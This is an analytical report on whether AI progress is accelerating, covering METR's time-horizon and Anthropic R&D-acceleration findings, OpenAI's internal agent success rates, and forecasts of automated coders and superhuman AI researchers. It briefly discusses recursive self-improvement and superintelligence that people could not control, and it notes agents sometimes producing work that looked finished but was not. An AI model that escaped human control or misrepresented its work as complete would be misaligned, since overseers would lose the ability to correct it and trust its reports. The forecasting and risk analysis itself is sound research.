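A pair of straight lines would mean that progress sped up once, when developers adopted reasoning models, and has been steady since. An upward curve would mean that progress keeps speeding up, as it would if each generation of AI helped to build the next one faster. The data from before April 2026 slightly favour a single change. Epoch AI links that change to reinforcement learning and to giving models more computing power when they answer. Human researchers could have introduced both without much help from AI.

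WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to detect a change reliably.

Time horizons might also accelerate for a reason unrelated to AI research. Todd reports that many people argue that once a model can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks of several weeks, it should manage tasks of several months too, since the skills are the same. A reader of his post objected that people don't work that way, because a junior programmer who can reliably finish a feature in a few weeks isn't ready to run a project lasting years. Nobody can say which view is closer to the truth until METR has enough tasks of that length.

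### Tidy tasks and messy work

All three of the Epoch AI measures that show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on this same kind of task, so scores can rise faster than ability at work that is harder to check.

METR's researchers acknowledge that their tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes their list of differences in *Against the METR graph*. Software scores every task, which limits the need for judgement. No task involves working or competing with anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin also notes that in METR's original paper, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which he thinks should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the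 figure doesn't show what current models can do, but a similar gap appears in METR's later work. Agents' scores dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

A model that makes no technical errors can still do worse on real jobs than on benchmarks. Suppose an eight-hour job includes four decisions that no test covers, such as what the client wants or which result is worth pursuing, and the model gets each right 80% of the time. It would get all four right about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). On a benchmark that specifies everything in advance, the model wouldn't have to make those decisions, so it would score 100%.

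METR's November update included some less tidy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move toward such tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

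METR's NanoGPT experiment had no pass mark. It instead measured each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement for the same money. The six models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys about 22 hours of human work. That is well short of a research project, but the newer models made real progress on a problem where older ones made none.

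### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can now see how agents do on work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents managed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those for launching one, and 25% of those for writing the code that runs finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents also sometimes produced work that looked finished but needed substantial correction.

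In his November essay, Naam converts such figures into 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The horizons people project for current models from their ECI scores and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that METR's chart may be right about a benchmark but is badly misleading about the use that matters most, improving AI itself. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied.

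Richard Hanania, a political commentator, took up the argument approvingly in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. A critic had told him that METR's chart, the ECI and similar measures point to very short timelines, and Hanania used Naam's chart as a reason to doubt that.

Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027*, which he criticises, had already warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones. METR also cautions that its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need as little as a tenth of the time. If OpenAI and Google count their own researchers' hours, this difference could account for a factor of ten in the gap, leaving a factor of three or four for messiness and everything else.

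A constant gap would also matter less than it seems, because a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would quickly close a gap of this size, which is why he emphasizes the rate of growth so heavily.

OpenAI's figures can support both sides on that point. Drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but they didn't become much more reliable on short ones.

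The 50% result is more reliable than the 80% result because the 50% horizon in October is close to the length of the tasks OpenAI measured. The 80% result depends on extending the curve down to tasks far shorter than two hours. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculation would give an 80% horizon of 24 minutes instead of 16. Naam had more detailed data, but his comparison of growth rates covers only four months. Researchers also choose which tasks to give their agents, so if they hand over messier work as the agents improve, success rates will understate the progress.

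### Which trends can be read

The ECI has grown quickly and steadily since 2024. METR's 50% horizon has also grown quickly over that period, but the data are too noisy to tell whether the growth rate is steady or slowly rising. WeirdML scores have improved steadily for as long as Epoch AI has data.

The evidence that growth has sped up comes from data going back to 2023, in which the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index all start rising faster when reasoning models arrive. None of them yet clearly shows that progress on publicly tested models has sped up again.

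METR's pre-November figures above 16 hours can't be read as a trend, and one update with new tasks isn't enough to replace them. The 80% horizons inside companies can't yet be read as a trend either, because Google has published data for only one period and OpenAI changed its method between September and November. If OpenAI keeps the new method and also reports success on tasks shorter than two hours, another year of data should show whether reliability on real work is keeping up with the benchmarks.

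## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how much it helps researchers build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point and calls for direct evidence from inside AI companies. Most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after Anthropic let METR examine internal records.

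### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon limit it. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave them:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
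- figures on the computing power used in training and on gains in efficiency
- staff numbers, and records that credited progress to particular people
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
- counts of code written, and spending on AI agents over time

They also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and helped analyse it, so the assessment is less independent than if METR had run its own tests.

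Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

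### Two years of progress in one

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong reader re-plotted METR's chart and put the new trend at 29 points a year, which, divided by 1.9, implies an earlier rate of about 15.

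The estimate relies partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Before Anthropic included its latest internal models, it gave an estimate of about 1.7 in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for one of its Haiku models.

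METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which software or another model can grade.

After seeing the internal data, most of those who worked on the project came to believe that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though some disagreement remained. The team had not expected this. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate.

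METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, including a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments, and saw no significant bottleneck. This is one of its less secure findings, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The confidence interval accounts only for the noise in one way of fitting the trend. Lorica reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers.

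One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic was catching up. If the industry's best models gain 15 points a year, and a company that has kept pace ten points behind draws level within a year, it gains 25 points that year. That is 1.7 times its earlier rate, though the best models have improved no faster than before. Catching up is also easier than leading, because competitors have already shown what is possible. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up, and METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

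OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. On its internal version of the index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the whole industry since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. The two figures cover different models and periods, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer. But if AI were now doubling the speed of research everywhere, a company that uses it as heavily as OpenAI should probably show a larger effect.

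The rise at Anthropic may also include a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was a larger kind of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, and a larger model can score higher without a change in the pace of research. dprkay thinks METR's data rule out a jump with no change in trend afterwards, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. On a trend of 29 points a year, subtracting a one-off gain of about four points would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6.

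The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which an average over the whole year would hide. AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. On the other hand, the index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, and the success rates at OpenAI and Google suggest that models are much less reliable on messier research work.

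### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up without any help from its models, for example by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a higher rate of progress only if its growth had sped up.

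METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, 80% of the increase is 0.8, so AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the speedups from AI and other causes multiply instead of adding, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues also use. This factor, called the AI-attributable acceleration, would be only about 1.3 if overall progress were 1.4 times as fast, as in the analysis that includes other developers.

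According to Naam, the economists Imas and Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which makes a confident claim only about training compute. Money also buys staff, data and chips for experiments, factors to which METR acknowledges it may have given too little weight.

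METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress began to accelerate in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. This is plausible, since a new model can affect the next one only after researchers have used it for a while and trained a successor on the results. The first months of faster progress are therefore the weakest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

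Anthropic's estimates were lower. Mowshowitz notes that the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. According to Naam, Anthropic said AI would soon double the company's pace of progress, which implies that it had not yet done so. This is consistent with METR's figures, because if overall progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the gain, AI alone has slightly less than doubled it.

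The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of the report and the policy. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

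### Staff reports of a twelvefold gain

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, staff had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls.

METR calls such reports "challenging to interpret". In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had questioned the company's staff surveys because the samples were small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could affect the answers. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

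People may also count work that adds little. If an engineer has an AI build five charts that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make, output rises several times over but research barely speeds up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends adjusting for such low-value tasks. It also suggests asking employees who have thought carefully about the subject, even if they are not a representative sample.

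In the simple growth model, staff who are 12 times as productive speed up progress by a factor of only 1.6. If they overestimate their gain threefold and are really four times as productive, the factor is 1.3. The reports are therefore consistent with a speed-up of the size METR found, but also with a much smaller one.

A randomised trial would normally be the best way to check what people say about their own productivity. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. It began a second trial that August with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second trial no longer gives a reliable answer, because a growning number of developers refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.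 Those who stay probably gain the least from it, so the measured benefit is too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. It is also hard to measure how long a task takes when developers run several agents at once.

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by asking 101 research employees what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below Anthropic's figure of 12.

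Under the simple growth model, OpenAI's answers imply that AI speeds up progress by about 11% if it makes up for losing 40% of a team's staff, and by about 15% if it makes up for losing 30% of the team's computing power. These figures are only roughly comparable with Anthropic's, since OpenAI's staff may have assumed that they could still use older agents, and a team that loses 40% of its members also loses knowledge that agents can't replace. But asking about trade-offs may discourage exaggeration, because people have to weigh AI against something else they need.

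### Counting the work that agents do

Companies also measure how much research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures would be too high if those models overrate Claude's role.

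The index is a poor guide to speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with the 74% it doesn't lead, so the total speed-up could be much larger. It could also be smaller if the work Claude leads is less important or takes longer to check.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

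The word "intern" suggests more independence than the data support. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, agents still needed help more than half the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which requires only that the system can do such tasks under direction. Researchers still rarely gave their agents high-level planning to do.

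Use of these agents has grown quickly. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. By October, the median was $2,400, and the top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for human work, $2,400 would pay two people for a day. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, but the spending suggests it finds the agents useful, since it could instead use the same chips for experiments or sell access to them.

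OpenAI also counts "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of continuous work by an agent. Between May and October, the number per researcher per day rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7. But the count doesn't distinguish between work that solves a problem and work that leads nowhere. TechRadar points out that more code and more experiments don't prove that research is progressing faster either. Despite the increase in agent use, OpenAI's average rate of progress on the capabilities index was only slightly above the industry's. Some of the effect may be delayed, because much of the extra work went into models that OpenAI had not finished.

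### Where the ideas come from

Agents might matter more if they improved the choice of research directions as well as carrying out the work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. The pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people, although models helped implement those ideas.

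Some pretraining researchers working on GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the stages after pretraining) and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

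The answers depend on memory, and researchers may be reluctant to credit a program for their best work. Even so, the answers suggest a change in one part of the process within a few months. One researcher said they had no confidence people would keep their advantage in choosing ideas for long. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop", low-quality work that needs close checking before large-scale use.

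Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested agents that had to make such choices themselves. They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing power to investigate the questions and write papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

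The agents could do the engineering but made poor decisions about what to pursue. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on low-quality or artificial data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious goals, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. When AI reviewers found weaknesses in a draft, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their AI budget unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

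Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach because they had spent months on the same questions. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results in a later run on one of the papers, but Anthropic's internal models are newer than both models tested. Still, Kirgis and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the agents available in mid-2026 could run a research project alone.

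METR's findings are compatible with this. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working by itself, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. A researcher who decides what to try can let agents write the code and monitor the training runs, and so avoid the decisions that went wrong in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. We can't infer from the success of this division of labour how fast research would go without the researcher.

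### The redactions and what outsiders can check

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and increase the risks METR is worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

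Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He notes that OpenAI has published detailed success rates for its agents and that Google has started to do the same. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all but wants less redaction. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

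McCandlish's argument is strongest for technical methods that a competitor could copy. It is less convincing for the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, at least where METR could explain it without describing those methods. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to control what was published, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

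Outsiders can test Anthropic's released models and compare their scores with those of earlier ones. Mowshowitz grants that, based on those models alone, one can still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Ruling this out requires the scores of the unreleased models, and only METR and Anthropic have seen the data behind them. Outsiders also can't check how much of the speed-up comes from AI, what share of research Claude leads, or how OpenAI's agents perform on the company's own tasks. They can repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with newer agents if researchers with unpublished papers are willing to help.

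McCandlish said on 5 November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Another company report can't replace an outside check, but it could supply some of the missing evidence.

Future releases will be a better test. Anthropic's best models should gain about 15 AECI points over the next year at the earlier rate, or about 29 at the rate METR measured. Independent testers could detect a difference that large, even with a somewhat different index, as long as Anthropic releases its strongest models. If it keeps them for internal research, progress could speed up within the company while looking ordinary from outside.

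## Forecasts of when superhuman AI arrives

METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Within two weeks, several well-known forecasters had moved their dates for superhuman AI earlier. Published dates now range from 2027 to 2050, partly because many forecasters are predicting different things.

### How a staged forecast works

The AI Futures Project's model simulates AI progress in three stages. First, AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company, then it learns research taste, and finally the research loop runs mostly without people. The model tracks "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better software. The hardest part is guessing how much effective compute it takes to train an Automated Coder (AC).

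At first the project forecast the arrival of an AC by choosing the METR time horizon that an AC would need and estimating when models would reach it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, calls the weaknesses of this method huge. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will steepen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had required an 80% horizon of three years but cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change moves the date about six months earlier.

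The August update therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

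months until AC = *D* × log₂((*U*_AC − 1) / (*U*_now − 1))

Here *D* is the doubling time in months, *U*_now is the present uplift and *U*_AC is the uplift an AC would provide. Kokotajlo estimated *D* at 5 months, *U*_now at 2 and *U*_AC at 20. With these estimates, reaching the AC takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so it would arrive in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

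| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32, as in the project's full model | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2, the upper figure from METR's second trial | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04, the lower figure from that trial | Spring 2030 |

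The date depends much more on how useful AI is to programmers now than on how useful an AC would have to be. Nobody has a reliable figure for the present uplift, though METR thinks its trial understated it and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

Each forecaster chose his own inputs, ran the full model with all three methods, and adjusted the result for what he thought the model left out. The August update gives these dates for an AC:

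| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the project's members acknowledge that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. Lifland's long tail allows for shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes in the model. He made a similar allowance in 2025, when he forecast 2030 for a slightly stronger milestone, although an earlier model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

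After coding, the model estimates how quickly AI improves from the research taste of a median researcher to that of the best. Lifland's central estimate is that the best researcher's taste counts for four times as much as the median researcher's. He raised it slightly after seeing preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Those results may overstate AI's progress in research taste, because agents did badly in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where they had to judge for themselves which directions were worth pursuing.

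### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2027*, the scenario that made it famous. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level around the middle of the year. Superintelligence follows by early 2028. The scenario attracted attention partly because of a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo about the next five years of AI. The essay got many things right, though its predicted flood of AI propaganda never came.

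The title misled many readers about what the team believed. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a report in The Guardian, 2027 was the team's "most likely" date, and some members expected a longer wait. The most likely year can come well before the median. In Lifland's August forecast, the cumulative probability reaches 10% by mid-2027 and 50% two and a half years later, but takes another four decades to reach 90%.

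In December 2025 the project released a new model. 一色 (Isshiki) gives its representative dates as May 2031 for an AC and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. He attributes the delay to physical limits in the new model, such as shortages of electricity and chips and slow construction of data centres. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

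Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier. Based on METR's new measurements, both men had concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had also reached annual revenue of $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

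The August update found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The speed-up of AI research, which matters most for the later part of the scenario, was much further behind than the other measures. Events in China also differed from the scenario, in which the government had by then merged the country's AI projects.

### The November 2026 update

In November, Lifland and colleagues reversed that judgement about research speed. They infer from METR's report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the real speed-up five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. Now all of them expect a SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress by a lot. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range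 from 35% to 65%.

They reached these figures by comparing several extrapolations:

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | The productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
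| Speed-up per index point | Each new point on the capabilities index adds more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate count | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives a date of 2027 for a SAR without assuming any further acceleration. If it is right, a SAR could arrive then even if the research loop is too weak to sustain itself. But the method assumes that research taste improves linearly, and no established test measures taste.

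Forecasts extrapolated from automation levels depend heavily on the choice of curve. Anthropic said the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 92% in February 2027.

The filtered model starts from the ordinary one, which simulates the future many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges the forecasters consider plausible. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of these, a SAR arrived by February 2027, three months after they published. When they also required a speed-up of just 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because such simulations tend to have slower growth.

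But few simulations pass the filter. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. When something that unlikely happens, the model itself may be wrong, and filtering can't fix that. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted these would change the main result.

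Because the starting probability is so low, it also matters how far one trusts METR's estimate. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up, and METR would certainly report one if it were real. If METR had a 2% chance of reporting one that wasn't real, its report should raise that person's probability from 4% to 68%. If that chance were 20%, the report should raise it only to 17%. METR would not be surprised if total progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. Most of the other extrapolations also use Anthropic's data, directly or through METR, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

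Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He also complains that people are overreacting to one report, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration for months. Even well-informed outsiders had expected less acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

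### Christiano, Patel and the companies

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated distillation and amplification in 2018, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling it.

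METR's report and the sudden progress in mathematics and computer science were the two recent developments that changed Christiano's mind. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI did more for mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and its experiments need more computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention from AI companies. The comparison is better evidence that rapid progress could happen than of when it would happen, because results in AI research take much longer to check than proofs.

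Christiano also has a slower forecast that doesn't depend on a sudden acceleration. If progress continues as it has since 2018, he thinks that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he speaks only for himself, not for OpenAI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the view that a catastrophe could be months away an outlier, and says most people in AI safety still expect the extreme risks to be a few years off.

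Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. He thinks AI research is like mathematics in that a persistent enough AI can find many improvements people have missed. He also relies on conversations that nobody else can check. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes his account of someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months but could not say why.

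Some people at the AI companies do expect an AC by 2029, and this is still at least weak evidence that one will arrive by then. AI Futures Project points out that if nobody at the companies expected it, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

The companies' own dates are harder to interpret. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a company may set such a target to motivate staff or attract investors. OpenAI also says its reports on research acceleration do not mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true.

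In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put a 90% chance on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, though he thought it might come within a few years or even that year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*).

### Later dates and the sceptics

Scott Alexander helped with *AI 2027* but expects a longer wait. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks models already have enough raw intelligence but are too easily confused and too poor at acting on their own. His reasons for later dates include a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028 and the possibility that progress is harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, because there is less data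 from people at the top.

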